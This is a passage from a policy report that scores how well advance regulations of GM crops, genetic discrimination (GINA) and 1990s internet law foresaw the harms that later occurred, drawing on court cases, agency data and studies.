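There was no comparable plan for weeds. In 1997 Monsanto scientists, Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, argued in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, because farmers had sprayed it for more than twenty years without producing a confirmed resistant weed and engineers had needed elaborate changes to make a crop tolerate it. But according to *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2018), resistant ryegrass had already turned up in an Australian apple orchard in 1996, the year American farmers first planted glyphosate-resistant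 soybeans. By the time of that review, 38 weed species in 37 countries had evolved resistance.

Each agency's powers left a gap.

- **USDA** could regulate a GM crop only as a possible "plant pest", something that injures plants as a disease or insect does. Wright (2010), in *Testimony of Ms. Ann Wright*, told Congress on the department's behalf that it must find a plant pest risk before it can refuse to deregulate a crop fully, and that resistance in weeds "does not constitute a plant pest risk". USDA could describe the problem in an environmental review but could not act on it. For the same reason it had never considered partial deregulation, which might have let it attach conditions.
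- **FDA** looked at food safety, through consultations that GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, describes as voluntary.
- **EPA** regulated pesticides. A Bt plant is one, but a glyphosate-tolerant plant makes no pesticide. The glyphosate that farmers spray on it does fall under EPA, which had registered the product long before the crops existed.

The legal excuse is weaker for EPA, which could have attached conditions to the use of glyphosate on the new crops, much as it required refuges for Bt seed. In 2014 it required the manufacturer of Enlist Duo, a mixture of glyphosate and an older weedkiller called 2,4-D, to look for resistant weeds and respond to them. The law explains why USDA did nothing, but EPA's inaction looks more like a failure to expect the problem, or to think it worth a fight with farmers.

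A rule for weeds would also have been harder to design. An unsprayed refuge full of weeds shades the crop and leaves seed in the soil for years. Weeds with a single copy of a glyphosate-resistance gene also often survive the spray, so diluting resistance through interbreeding works much less well for them than for moths. The usual remedy is to vary the methods of control by rotating weedkillers or ploughing, but farmers who do this give up much of the convenience they bought the seed for.

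USDA argued in its defence in 2010 that weeds had evolved resistance to other weedkillers long before GM crops, and that restricting the crops would push farmers back to costlier and often more harmful methods. It was right about the history, and the Australian orchard contained no GM crop. But of the 24 glyphosate-resistant species known when *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) appeared, 16 grew in fields of glyphosate-tolerant crops. The crops sped up an existing process by encouraging farmers to rely on one chemical over vast areas.

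The replacements have caused problems too. Farmers turned to crops that tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller that drifts on the wind, and in 2017 it injured an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans. Some populations of waterhemp, one of the worst weeds in the American Midwest, now resist glufosinate, which AgWeb's *End of an Era* describes as the last dependable option for many farmers once the crop is up. Michigan State University's *2026 Status of herbicide-resistant weeds in Michigan* (2026) also reports waterhemp resistant to 2,4-D, one of the two weedkillers in Enlist Duo. In April, Heap's *Current Status of the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (2026) listed 274 species resistant to at least one weedkiller.

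The American rules did not foresee resistant weeds. The EU's 2001 directive came closer, since it required applicants to assess any change in how farmers would grow and manage a crop. But that requirement is too general to count as a forecast of resistant weeds, which had already started to appear by then.

### The monarch butterfly

In May 1999 Losey, Rayor and Carter reported in *Nature* that they had dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and fed them to monarch caterpillars. Milkweed is the caterpillars' only food, and it often grows in and around maize fields. After four days 44% of the caterpillars had died, while none had died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The result alarmed the public, partly because the monarch is the best-loved butterfly in North America.

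The experiment showed that the pollen could harm caterpillars, but gave little indication of how much they would encounter outdoors, because the researchers had not measured how much pollen they applied or how much lands on milkweed in the field. Several teams then studied this in the fields and published their results together in 2001. They found that maize sheds its pollen for only a short time, which overlaps only partly with the caterpillars' feeding, and that the amount on the leaves rarely reached a harmful level. They judged the effect on the monarch population negligible. One early type of Bt maize did have dangerously toxic pollen, but it made up less than 2% of the crop and was already being phased out.

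The predicted harm from Bt pollen therefore counts as a false alarm. The hazard was real, but exposure stayed low because of weather and timing rather than any rule.

GM crops may have harmed monarchs through the weedkiller used with them, at a time when attention was focused on the insecticide. Glyphosate-tolerant crops let farmers clear milkweed from their fields far more thoroughly than before, and some ecologists blame this loss for part of the butterfly's decline. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies, 2016) found that research had not shown this to be the cause, though scientists still disagreed.

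### StarLink and the safety of GM food

In 1998 EPA approved StarLink, a Bt maize, for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that people would be allergic to the maize's toxin. The toxin broke down slowly in heat and in simulated stomach acid, as many food allergens do. In September 2000 campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled some 300 products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected blood from 17 people whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction. None had antibodies to the StarLink protein, although EPA's advisers thought the test too weak to rule out an allergy.

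The EPA had foreseen a possible allergen but wrongly assumed that farmers and grain stores could keep maize grown for animal feed separate from maize grown for food. It later stopped approving GM crops for feed alone.

Genetic modification can introduce allergens into food. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make a better animal feed, then tested the beans against blood from people with nut allergies. Most of the samples reacted, and the company dropped the product. The FDA advised developers to run such tests, but a firm afraid of lawsuits might have run them anyway. Because we cannot tell whether the FDA's advice made the difference, the question of allergenic food remains unresolved.

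The evidence on toxic food is much stronger. The National Academies committee compared health trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people have eaten little. It found no difference in the pattern of cancers or other diseases that GM food could explain, and no substantiated evidence that GM food was riskier than its conventional equivalent. National trends would miss a small effect, but the committee also looked at animal feeding studies and chemical analyses, which supported the same conclusion. *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits* (Pellegrino, Bedini and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 years of field data and found less fungal poison in GM maize than in ordinary maize. Fungi enter the grain through wounds made by insects, and Bt maize has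 fewer of these wounds.

### Genes and grain that travelled

Modified genes did spread beyond the fields. A 2010 survey of North Dakota roadsides found GM oilseed rape growing wild, including two plants that combined tolerance to two weedkillers. In Oregon, a glyphosate-tolerant lawn grass escaped from trial fields and crossed with wild grasses. Yet the National Academies found no case in which a gene from a GM crop had done ecological damage through a wild relative. That may be because of the traits sold so far. Tolerance to a weedkiller gives a wild plant no advantage where nobody sprays, but a gene for surviving drought might help it, so the fear remains unresolved.

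The damage from stray genes was commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in the American harvest, and foreign buyers restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million, though nobody had shown that the rice was unsafe. Under the American framework, regulators assessed whether each product was safe but did not consider the harm to farmers whose customers didn't want it.

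### Scoring the crop rules

| Feared harm | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pests evolve resistance to Bt crops | Hit | At least 35 cases of practical resistance, though refuges held it down in some pests |
| GM food is toxic | False alarm | No difference in health trends, feeding studies or chemical analyses that points to harm |
| GM food causes allergies | Unresolved | A real hazard in one soybean, which its developer dropped, and no confirmed victims |
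| Bt crops harm harmless insects | False alarm | Pollen in the field rarely reached harmful levels |
| Spreading genes damage wild plants | Unresolved | Genes have spread without known ecological damage, but few traits have had the chance |

One of the five harms the rule-makers feared occurred, a hit rate of 20%, or 25% if toxic and allergenic food count as a single fear. They missed resistant weeds and rejected harvests, so they had feared one of the three harms that occurred, a coverage of 33%. Hansen and Tickner, who reviewed 88 supposed false alarms, classed GM crops as undecided, which fits the two unresolved fears better than the other three.

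Resistant weeds complicate the expectation that regulators predict physical harms well and behavioural ones badly. Weeds and insects evolved resistance through the same process, and in both cases the speed depended on what farmers chose to do. The difference was that entomologists had a worked-out model, a published warning and an agency with the power to act on them.

### Europe's halt and its new law

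Smyth and Pavlovich argue in *Innovation and biotechnology* that the rules were roughly in proportion to the risks for the first 25 years, then became needlessly strict under political pressure, and that hungry countries suffered as a result. Their editorial asserts this harm without measuring it, and crop bans are only one of many causes of hunger. The record does support them on food safety, since Europeans ate little GM food for decades and show no health benefit from having avoided it.

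The EU has now partly accepted that argument. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the adoption of a law on 17 June 2026 for plants that breeders make by editing the plant's own DNA or adding genes from plants it could cross with. The law treats plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, called NGT-1, much like ordinary plants once officials confirm their status. Plants with more extensive changes, called NGT-2, stay under the GM rules and need a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale.

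The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GM rules cover all these plants. The law also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot qualify for the lighter class, however small the edit. In the crops of the 1990s, those two traits led to resistant weeds and insects.

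## Did genetic discrimination arrive as the 2008 US law expected?

Genetic discrimination means treating people worse because of their genes or their family's medical history, usually while they are still healthy. Fear of it grew with the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. Doctors could increasingly tell healthy people they had a raised risk of breast cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and many Americans worried that employers and insurers would want that information. In May 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). The harm it targeted depended almost entirely on how companies would choose to use the information, so this case is a good test of Parson's suggestion that harms driven by behaviour are hard to predict.

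### What the law forbids

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015), Title I of the law prohibits health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, for instance in deciding whom to cover or what to charge. Title II prohibits employers from using it to hire, fire, promote or assign work and, with some exceptions, from requesting, requiring or buying it. An employer can therefore break the law just by asking for genetic information, even if the worker refuses to answer.

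The law protects information about a person's genetic tests, their relatives' genetic tests, and their relatives' illnesses. Congress included relatives' illnesses because an employer could use them as a substitute for a test.

Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder caused by a single faulty copy of one gene. If a healthy woman of 30 has a mother with the disease, she has a 50% chance of having inherited the faulty copy. Under GINA, her health insurer may not raise her premium because of that risk, and her employer may not ask about her mother. But GINA does not cover life insurance, disability insurance (which replaces the income of people too ill to work) or long-term care insurance (which pays for nursing homes and home help). It does not stop companies selling these policies from asking about her mother, asking for her test results or turning her down.

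Her protection at work under GINA also weakens if she falls ill, because the law does not count a person's own diagnosed disease as genetic information. One woman lost her GINA claim against the city of Chicago for this reason, after telling the court that her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's. Sick workers have to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act instead.

Employers may also collect genetic information through voluntary wellness programmes, which offer staff health checks and advice. The government has struggled to define "voluntary" when workers are offered money to join. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title II, let employers offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health cover to workers who joined programmes that collected medical data. A federal court rejected the rule the next year because the agency had not adequately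 explained the 30% figure.

### A ban written ahead of the practice

Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, calls GINA the first American antidiscrimination law written before the discrimination had taken hold. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the later laws on age and disability all responded to a long record of exclusion. In 2008, supporters and opponents of GINA agreed that no such record existed for genetic information. Roberts found only three federal claims of genetic discrimination from before the law.

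- Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California tested the blood and urine of new staff for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle cell without telling them. An appeals court revived some of the workers' claims in 1998, and the parties settled for $2.2 million.
- Burlington Northern Santa Fe, a railway company, secretly tested workers who had complained of carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful wrist condition, for a genetic predisposition to it. The company also settled for $2.2 million.
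- Terri Sergeant, a manager at an insurance company, lost her job after doctors diagnosed an inherited lung disorder, and then lost her health, disability and life insurance. The EEOC investigated and supported her complaint.

Opponents of the bill argued that workers could already pursue genetic discrimination claims under other laws, and called it "a remedy in search of a problem".

Louise Slaughter, the congresswoman who introduced the first version of the bill in 1995, thought the evidence was stronger. Her *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (2013) cites a 1996 survey in which 13% of respondents believed that they or a relative had lost or been denied a job because of a genetic condition. But the survey recorded beliefs rather than confirmed cases, and many people with genetic conditions are already ill. Roberts found the same problem in stories the public sent to a government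 advisory committee. One mother complained that her son's dental insurance would not pay for dentures he needed because of an inherited condition, but GINA would not have helped him.

Slaughter also argued that fear of discrimination was itself doing harm, because people were avoiding tests that might have helped them and staying out of medical research. Even among specialists in genetic counselling, 26% said in a survey that they would take a genetic test under a false name. This harm was already happening in 2008, so GINA was a reaction to it, and the score excludes it. The law doesn't seem to have ended the fear. In a 2010 survey reported by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of Americans were worried about who could see their genetic information.

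### The first ten years in court

Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, searched two legal databases and found 184 federal court decisions involving a GINA claim between November 2009, when the employment rules took effect, and June 2018. In about 60% of them, the workers had described nothing that could support such a claim. That left 48 separate cases with a plausible claim, an average of fewer than six a year in a country with well over 100 million workers.

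None of the 48 cases involved a worker who had chosen to take a genetic test and then suffered because of the result, which was the situation Congress mainly had in mind. In nine cases, workers in effect argued that any trait with a biological basis, including race, allergies, HIV and an overactive thyroid, counted as genetic information, but judges rejected the argument.

Most of the successful claims were about employers asking for information they had no right to. In the best-known case, Atlas Logistics, a company in Georgia, took cheek swabs from workers to find out who had been defecating in its warehouse. The law covers all genetic tests, including those unrelated to disease, and a jury awarded the workers $2.2 million.

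Areheart and Roberts conclude that critics who call GINA a failure are judging it by the wrong standard. They concede that it may not have calmed people's fears about medical testing, but they think it has worked well as a privacy law, because workers can sue an employer for asking for genetic information without having to prove that they lost a job because of it. They want Congress to extend this approach to other sensitive data, such as data from social media profiles and fitness trackers.

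The study is right about the legal design, but its mix of cases is weak evidence of how often employers discriminate. Applicants can see a question on a medical form, but they rarely learn why an employer rejected them. Most court cases would therefore concern such questions even if many employers were quietly using the answers. The study also covers only employment, since Title I gives patients no direct right to sue a health insurer, and it leaves out disputes that ended before a judge wrote an opinion.

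### Charges filed with the EEOC

Workers normally have to file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue, so charges cover more disputes than court decisions do. The figures below come from the EEOC (2025), the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) and Lathrop GPM's *EEOC FY2022 Statistics Released*, a law firm's summary. The federal fiscal year ends in September.

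| Fiscal year | Charges citing GINA | Share of all charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 0.20% |
| 2016 | 238 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 0.65% |
| 2022 | 444 | 0.60% |
| 2023 | 361 | 0.45% |

The number of genetic discrimination charges barely changed for a decade while genetic testing became far cheaper and more common. It doubled in 2020, possibly because employers started asking about illness in workers' households during the pandemic, which can count as asking for family medical history. In 2023 genetic discrimination still made up less than half a per cent of all charges, and disability charges outnumbered genetic ones by about 80 to one.

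A charge is only an accusation, and of the 1,350 charges citing GINA that the EEOC closed from 2016 to 2020, roughly one in five ended with a benefit for the worker or a finding that the complaint had merit. The cases the agency publicises mostly concern family medical history. Founders Pavilion, a nursing home operator, asked new staff about it in medical exams and paid $370,000 in 2014 to settle a suit that also included disability and pregnancy claims. In 2023 Dollar General, a discount chain, settled for $1 million after requiring applicants at an Alabama warehouse to say whether relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease.

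The EEOC has since stopped suing under the law. Duane Morris' *Signaling a Slowdown* (2025) found no GINA lawsuits among the agency's filings for fiscal 2025, and an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq found none in the first half of fiscal 2026. Both link the agency's choice of cases to the change of president, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of what employers are doing.

### Why are there so few cases?

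Roberts predicted in 2010 that if genetic discrimination never became common, nobody would know whether GINA had been "wildly successful or totally unnecessary". Prevented harms are often hard to tell from false alarms. The lack of cases could plausibly mean that the law deterred employers, that employers never wanted the data, or that victims cannot tell that they were discriminated against.

Cases were already rare before 2008, which deterrence by GINA cannot explain. By then more than 30 states had banned genetic discrimination by employers, and Roberts found that nobody had brought an employment case under any of those laws. In the remaining states, employers faced only general laws such as the disability act, yet there were just three federal claims nationwide. The weakness in this comparison is that less genetic information was available to discriminate with. Only about 1,270 clinical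 genetic tests existed in 2008, and reading a whole genome cost far more than the roughly $1,000 it cost ten years later.

Employers who broke the law provide better evidence. Dollar General was still asking applicants about family medical history years after GINA took effect, so the law had evidently not deterred it. The EEOC sued on behalf of 498 applicants who had to answer those questions, and also for applicants whose job offers the company had withdrawn. Although Dollar General had collected the information that Congress feared employers would misuse, the EEOC alleged that it withdrew the offers because of health problems the applicants already had, namely high blood pressure and poor eyesight.

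Employers may have little financial reason to test workers' genes. Suppose a worker carries a gene that raises her chance of serious illness by two percentage points over the four years she is likely to stay, and that her illness would cost the firm $50,000. The expected cost to the firm is $1,000, which hardly justifies a testing programme and the risk of a lawsuit. The expected cost is higher when the employer pays for health care, as many American employers do. Tonia Phillips, who carried a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, told the advisory committee that after she had preventive surgery her boss complained about insurance costs and offered to pay her to move to her husband's plan. So some employers do have a motive to discriminate, particularly small ones, where one patient can noticeably raise insurance costs.

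Hidden discrimination is harder to rule out. Before GINA passed, its supporters argued that victims often did not know why an employer or insurer had turned them down. Roberts replied that, if so, a new right to sue would not help them. Roberts was right about lawsuits, but the ban on asking for genetic data helps even people who never find out, because an employer without the data cannot use it.

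Some genetic discrimination may also appear in cases brought under other laws, which a count of GINA cases would miss. In 2020, according to CWC, an employers' association, a court became the first appeals court to let a worker try to prove that her genetic mutation was itself a disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### What insurers did where the law left them free

Life insurance is a useful comparison because the tests are the same but GINA does not apply. The motive to discriminate is also much stronger. Suppose a 20-year policy pays $500,000 on death, and a typical customer has a 2% chance of dying during the term. The insurer must collect $10,000 to cover the expected payout. For a customer with a gene that raises the chance to 20%, it would need $100,000. Insurers also worry that people who know they carry such a gene will buy large policies without disclosing it,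 which would raise prices for everyone else.

Life insurers have used genetic information. Phil Hardt, who had Huntington's disease, told the advisory committee that an insurer would sell his daughter life insurance only if she tested negative for the disease. After GINA passed, an American life insurer turned down a healthy 36-year-old woman because she carried a BRCA1 mutation. In 2020 Florida became the first state to stop life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results without a diagnosis.

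Evidence from other countries is similar. Australian researchers have confirmed cases in which life insurers refused or restricted cover because of a genetic test. The industry there agreed in 2019 to stop asking for results on smaller policies, and in September 2024 the government announced that it would ban the practice. In 2017 Canada passed a much broader law, which makes it a crime to require a genetic test or its results as a condition of any contract. While Parliament was debating it, Canadian life insurers offered to stop using test results for policies of up to C$250,000, which suggests that they had been using them.

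These cases show that companies will discriminate when a gene makes a large difference to their costs and no law stops them. Health insurers have a similar motive because they pay for treatment, so it was reasonable to fear that they would discriminate too. But GINA may not be what held them back. A 1996 federal law already prevented group health plans from using genetic information against individual members, and 48 states had their own restrictions by 2008. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has also stopped insurers from refusing almost anyone, or charging them more, because of their health.

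### Police searches and the 23andMe breach

While Congress was debating genetic discrimination by insurers and employers, companies began selling DNA tests directly to the public, mostly to people curious about their ancestry. Many customers then uploaded their results to websites that find relatives. In April 2018 police in California used one of these sites, GEDmatch, to identify the Golden State Killer, who had murdered at least 13 people in the 1970s and 1980s. They uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene, found his distant cousins and searched their family trees for suspects.

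Police searches of genealogy databases can help catch murderers, which is hard to call a harm, but they also expose people who never took a test, because a cousin's sample is enough to lead the police to them. The searches can also lead to the wrong person. In 2014 police investigating a 1996 murder in Idaho followed a partial match to a filmmaker in New Orleans, who was under suspicion for about a month before his own DNA cleared him.

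The largest loss of genetic privacy came from the testing companies. In October 2023, 23andMe, one of the biggest, disclosed that attackers had broken into customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. They got into about 14,000 accounts, but a feature that matches customers with relatives let them copy information on about 6.9 million people. Some of it appeared for sale online as lists of people with Jewish or Chinese ancestry.

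23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, leaving a court to decide who would get the genetic data of about 15 million customers. A nonprofit run by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business that July for $305 million and promised to keep to its privacy policies. Nobody has shown that the sale hurt customers, so only the breach counts here as a realized harm. GINA would have stopped an employer from buying the data to check on its workers, but it did not require the company to protect the data.

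### Scoring the genetic testing law

| Feared harm | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurers refuse cover or raise premiums because of genetic risk | Unresolved | Life insurers show that the motive is real, but several other laws also restrain health insurers |
| Employers reject or dismiss workers because of genetic risk | Unresolved | No court case in ten years rested on a test the worker chose to take, but victims may not know |
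| Employers test workers or question them about their families | Hit | Cheek swabs at Atlas Logistics and family history forms at Dollar General |

One of the three harms lawmakers feared occurred, a hit rate of 33%. They did not foresee discrimination by life insurers, police searches that reach innocent relatives, or the theft of data from testing companies. They therefore foresaw one of the four harms that occurred, a coverage of 25%.

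If everything employers might do with genetic information counted as a single fear, the hit rate would rise to 50% and coverage would stay at 25%. However, the misuse that worried Congress most has barely appeared in court. The miss on life insurance differed from the other two because Congress had been warned. Witnesses described the problem to a federal advisory committee four years before the law passed, but Congress left life insurers out. The other two misses involved hackers and detectives using large consumer DNA databases, which barely existed in 2008. Congress was unlikely to anticipate those uses in a law about employers and health insurers.

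## Did the internet laws of the 1990s foresee the internet's harms?

The internet opened to ordinary businesses in the early 1990s. Fewer than one American household in five was online in 1997, but lawmakers were already writing rules for the internet. In 1995 the European Union adopted the Data Protection Directive, which covered personal records on any kind of system. The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to keep indecent material away from children, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998 to limit the information websites could collect from them. The US government also restricted exports of strong encryption so that police and intelligence agencies could read the messages they intercepted.

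Facebook, YouTube and the iPhone came later, so the officials were making forecasts about the internet before its most popular uses existed.

### The pornography scare of 1995

In July 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn". It relied on a *Georgetown Law Journal* study by Marty Rimm, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm surveyed 917,410 images, descriptions, short stories and animations, most of them from adult bulletin boards, private services that customers dialled into by telephone. ClariNews (1995), an online news service, pointed out that these boards made customers prove they were over 18 and pay for each picture. On Usenet, the internet's public discussion system, only 3% of messages were pornographic image files.

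Senator Charles Grassley nevertheless told the Senate that 83.5% of the 900,000 images were pornographic and that they were all on the internet. The percentage described picture files in Usenet groups, while the total came from the whole survey. According to an account on the website of EFF, a digital rights group, Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University studied similar data and found that explicit material in Usenet groups made up less than 0.5% of all traffic. Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the *Time* story, recalled in Fortune (2015) that journalism schools taught it as an example of what not to do.

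Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" messages to a person under 18 or displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. Websites had a legal defense if they checked ages, for instance by requiring a credit card.

In June 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both bans in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The justices accepted the government's interest in protecting children, but found that the Act suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Congress had not defined "indecent" and had held no hearings on the Act's special problems. Age checks cost too much for most noncommercial sites, and the trial court expected parents to have reasonably effective filtering software soon. The government also argued that indecent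 material was driving people off the internet, but the justices rejected this because the number of users was growing so fast. That forecast was clearly wrong, but government lawyers made it after the Act had passed, so it is not one of the fears to score.

The lawmakers' main fear was correct, even though the study behind the alarm was poor. In a 2022 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 73% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had seen pornography online. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does, but the lawmakers had predicted that children would see it, and they did. The score is also unusually easy to settle, because the courts had removed the rule that might have prevented the harm. (Congress tried again with a narrower ban in 1998, and the courts blocked that too.)

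### The liability shield that survived

Section 230 of the Act, which was not at issue in the case, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, was responsible for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its forums. An earlier ruling had cleared a rival, CompuServe, that did not moderate. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, saw that these rulings gave companies a reason to leave all posts up. Under their amendment, a service is not treated as the publisher of its users' posts and may remove objectionable material without losing this protection.

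Section 230 was a response to a court ruling, so it was not an advance rule and this report does not score it. But it shaped how the law dealt with later harms. An anonymous user posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, using Kenneth Zeran's name, and strangers threatened Zeran by phone. In November 1997 an appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability, even though Zeran had told the company about the posts.

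### Children's data

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal details from children and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. Congress was therefore regulating an existing practice, but it was also predicting what that practice would lead to. Richard Bryan, the senator who sponsored the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, wanted parents to decide what companies could do with children's details. He also worried about children posting identifying information in chat rooms and pen-pal services, where strangers could use it to find them.

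The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a website to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and to any other site that actually knows a user is under 13.

Both fears came true. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle a case over YouTube, which had tracked viewers of children's channels to target ads at them. YouTube had told the toymaker Mattel that it was popular with children aged 6 to 11, but told other companies that it had no users under 13. The same year the FTC settled with Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok. The app had made children's profiles public by default, and adults had reportedly used it to contact children.

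The Act's weak point was that it relied on what a site "actually knows" about a user's age. Many sites only asked for a date of birth, and children lied. According to the magazine *Consumer Reports*, about 7.5 million Facebook users were under 13 by 2011, though the company's rules forbade it.

### How export rules weakened encryption at home

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign spies would use it to escape wiretaps. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that would have let the government hold a copy of each chip's key, but hardly anyone bought it.

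The export limits capped the length of encryption keys. A browser for foreign customers typically used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while Americans could use 128 bits. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and about 10 sextillion years to try every 128-bit key. Even in 1995, the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke the encryption on a 40-bit session in eight days using about 120 machines.

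The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but programmers left the weak modes in their software so that it could still work with older programs. Threatpost, a security news site, traced the FREAK and Logjam attacks of 2015 and the DROWN attack of early 2016 to these modes.

FREAK and Logjam work in a similar way. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a method of encryption. An attacker on the same network changes the browser's request to one for the weak export version, and a server that still supports it accepts. The attacker then breaks the short key and can read or alter the traffic. Researchers demonstrated FREAK against the National Security Agency's public website after breaking its key in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing.

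Logjam takes less computation per victim because many servers used the same 512-bit prime number to agree on keys. An attacker has to do the hard part of the calculation only once for each prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this in about a week for the most common prime. Breaking each connection then took about a minute, and they could attack connections to 80% of the servers that still accepted the export version of this key-agreement method.

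Researchers rather than thieves revealed the holes, and software makers patched them, so the known damage was modest. The holes still count as a missed harm. The regulators meant to weaken encryption for foreigners, but fifteen years after they dropped the policy, it was also putting Americans at risk.

Officials' original fear, that encryption would stop police reading intercepted messages, did come true, but slowly. According to the US courts' annual count of wiretaps, 2012 was the first year in which police reported that encryption had stopped them reading what they intercepted. This happened in four of that year's 3,395 wiretaps. If the export rules on encryption had been preventing the harm, it should have appeared soon after they were relaxed in 2000. More likely, few criminals bothered with encryption until apps made it automatic, as WhatsApp did for all its users in 2016. Police have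 also found ways round it. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and read messages as users wrote them.

The fear of spies, once a reason to restrict encryption, is now also a reason to use it. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some of the information gathered for court-ordered surveillance. The government's cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company running the app from reading messages.

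### Europe's rule for any technology

The EU's directive grew out of national laws from the 1970s, when governments and banks were moving their files onto computers. Lawmakers feared that organisations would gather records for one purpose and use them for another. The directive therefore required organisations to state their purpose, collect only the data they needed for it, keep the records accurate and delete them once they were no longer needed. It also gave people the right not to have important decisions about them, such as whether they could get credit, made by a computer alone by evaluating their personal characteristics. Its preamble said that the protection should not depend on the technique used, because otherwise companies could avoid it by changing technique.

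In 2014 this wording let the EU's highest court apply the directive to Google's search engine, which did not exist in 1995. The court ruled that people could ask Google to remove links to outdated information about them. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive but kept most of its principles.

The feared misuse happened on a scale nobody had described in 1995. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data on up to 87 million people, including the quiz takers and their friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to target voters. The British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law that implemented the directive. The 2018 regulation allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, which for Facebook would have been about $1.6 billion.

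The United States has no general law like the directive, and its courts have used rules against deception to deal with profiling. According to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### Harms before the courts in 2026

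In most of the American cases about children, the plaintiffs say that companies built features such as endless feeds, notifications and counts of "likes" to keep children online, and that many became addicted. None of the four rules of the 1990s addressed such design features.

A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The judge let the $6 million award stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed. In New Mexico, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, a jury awarded $375 million because Meta had hidden the mental health harms of its apps, and in August a judge added $567 million for measures to protect young users.

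The companies' main defence is Section 230. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported that, in the Los Angeles case, Meta argued the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. The two are hard to separate, since an endless feed wouldn't be addictive without content. But a company decides whether its feed ends and whether to send notifications during lessons, and those choices affect children whatever the posts are about.

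On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the defence less useful by ruling that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early must therefore usually go through a trial before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, object that the law's main value was to end bad cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that small sites will struggle to pay for long lawsuits. Meta, however, can afford to defend itself at trial.

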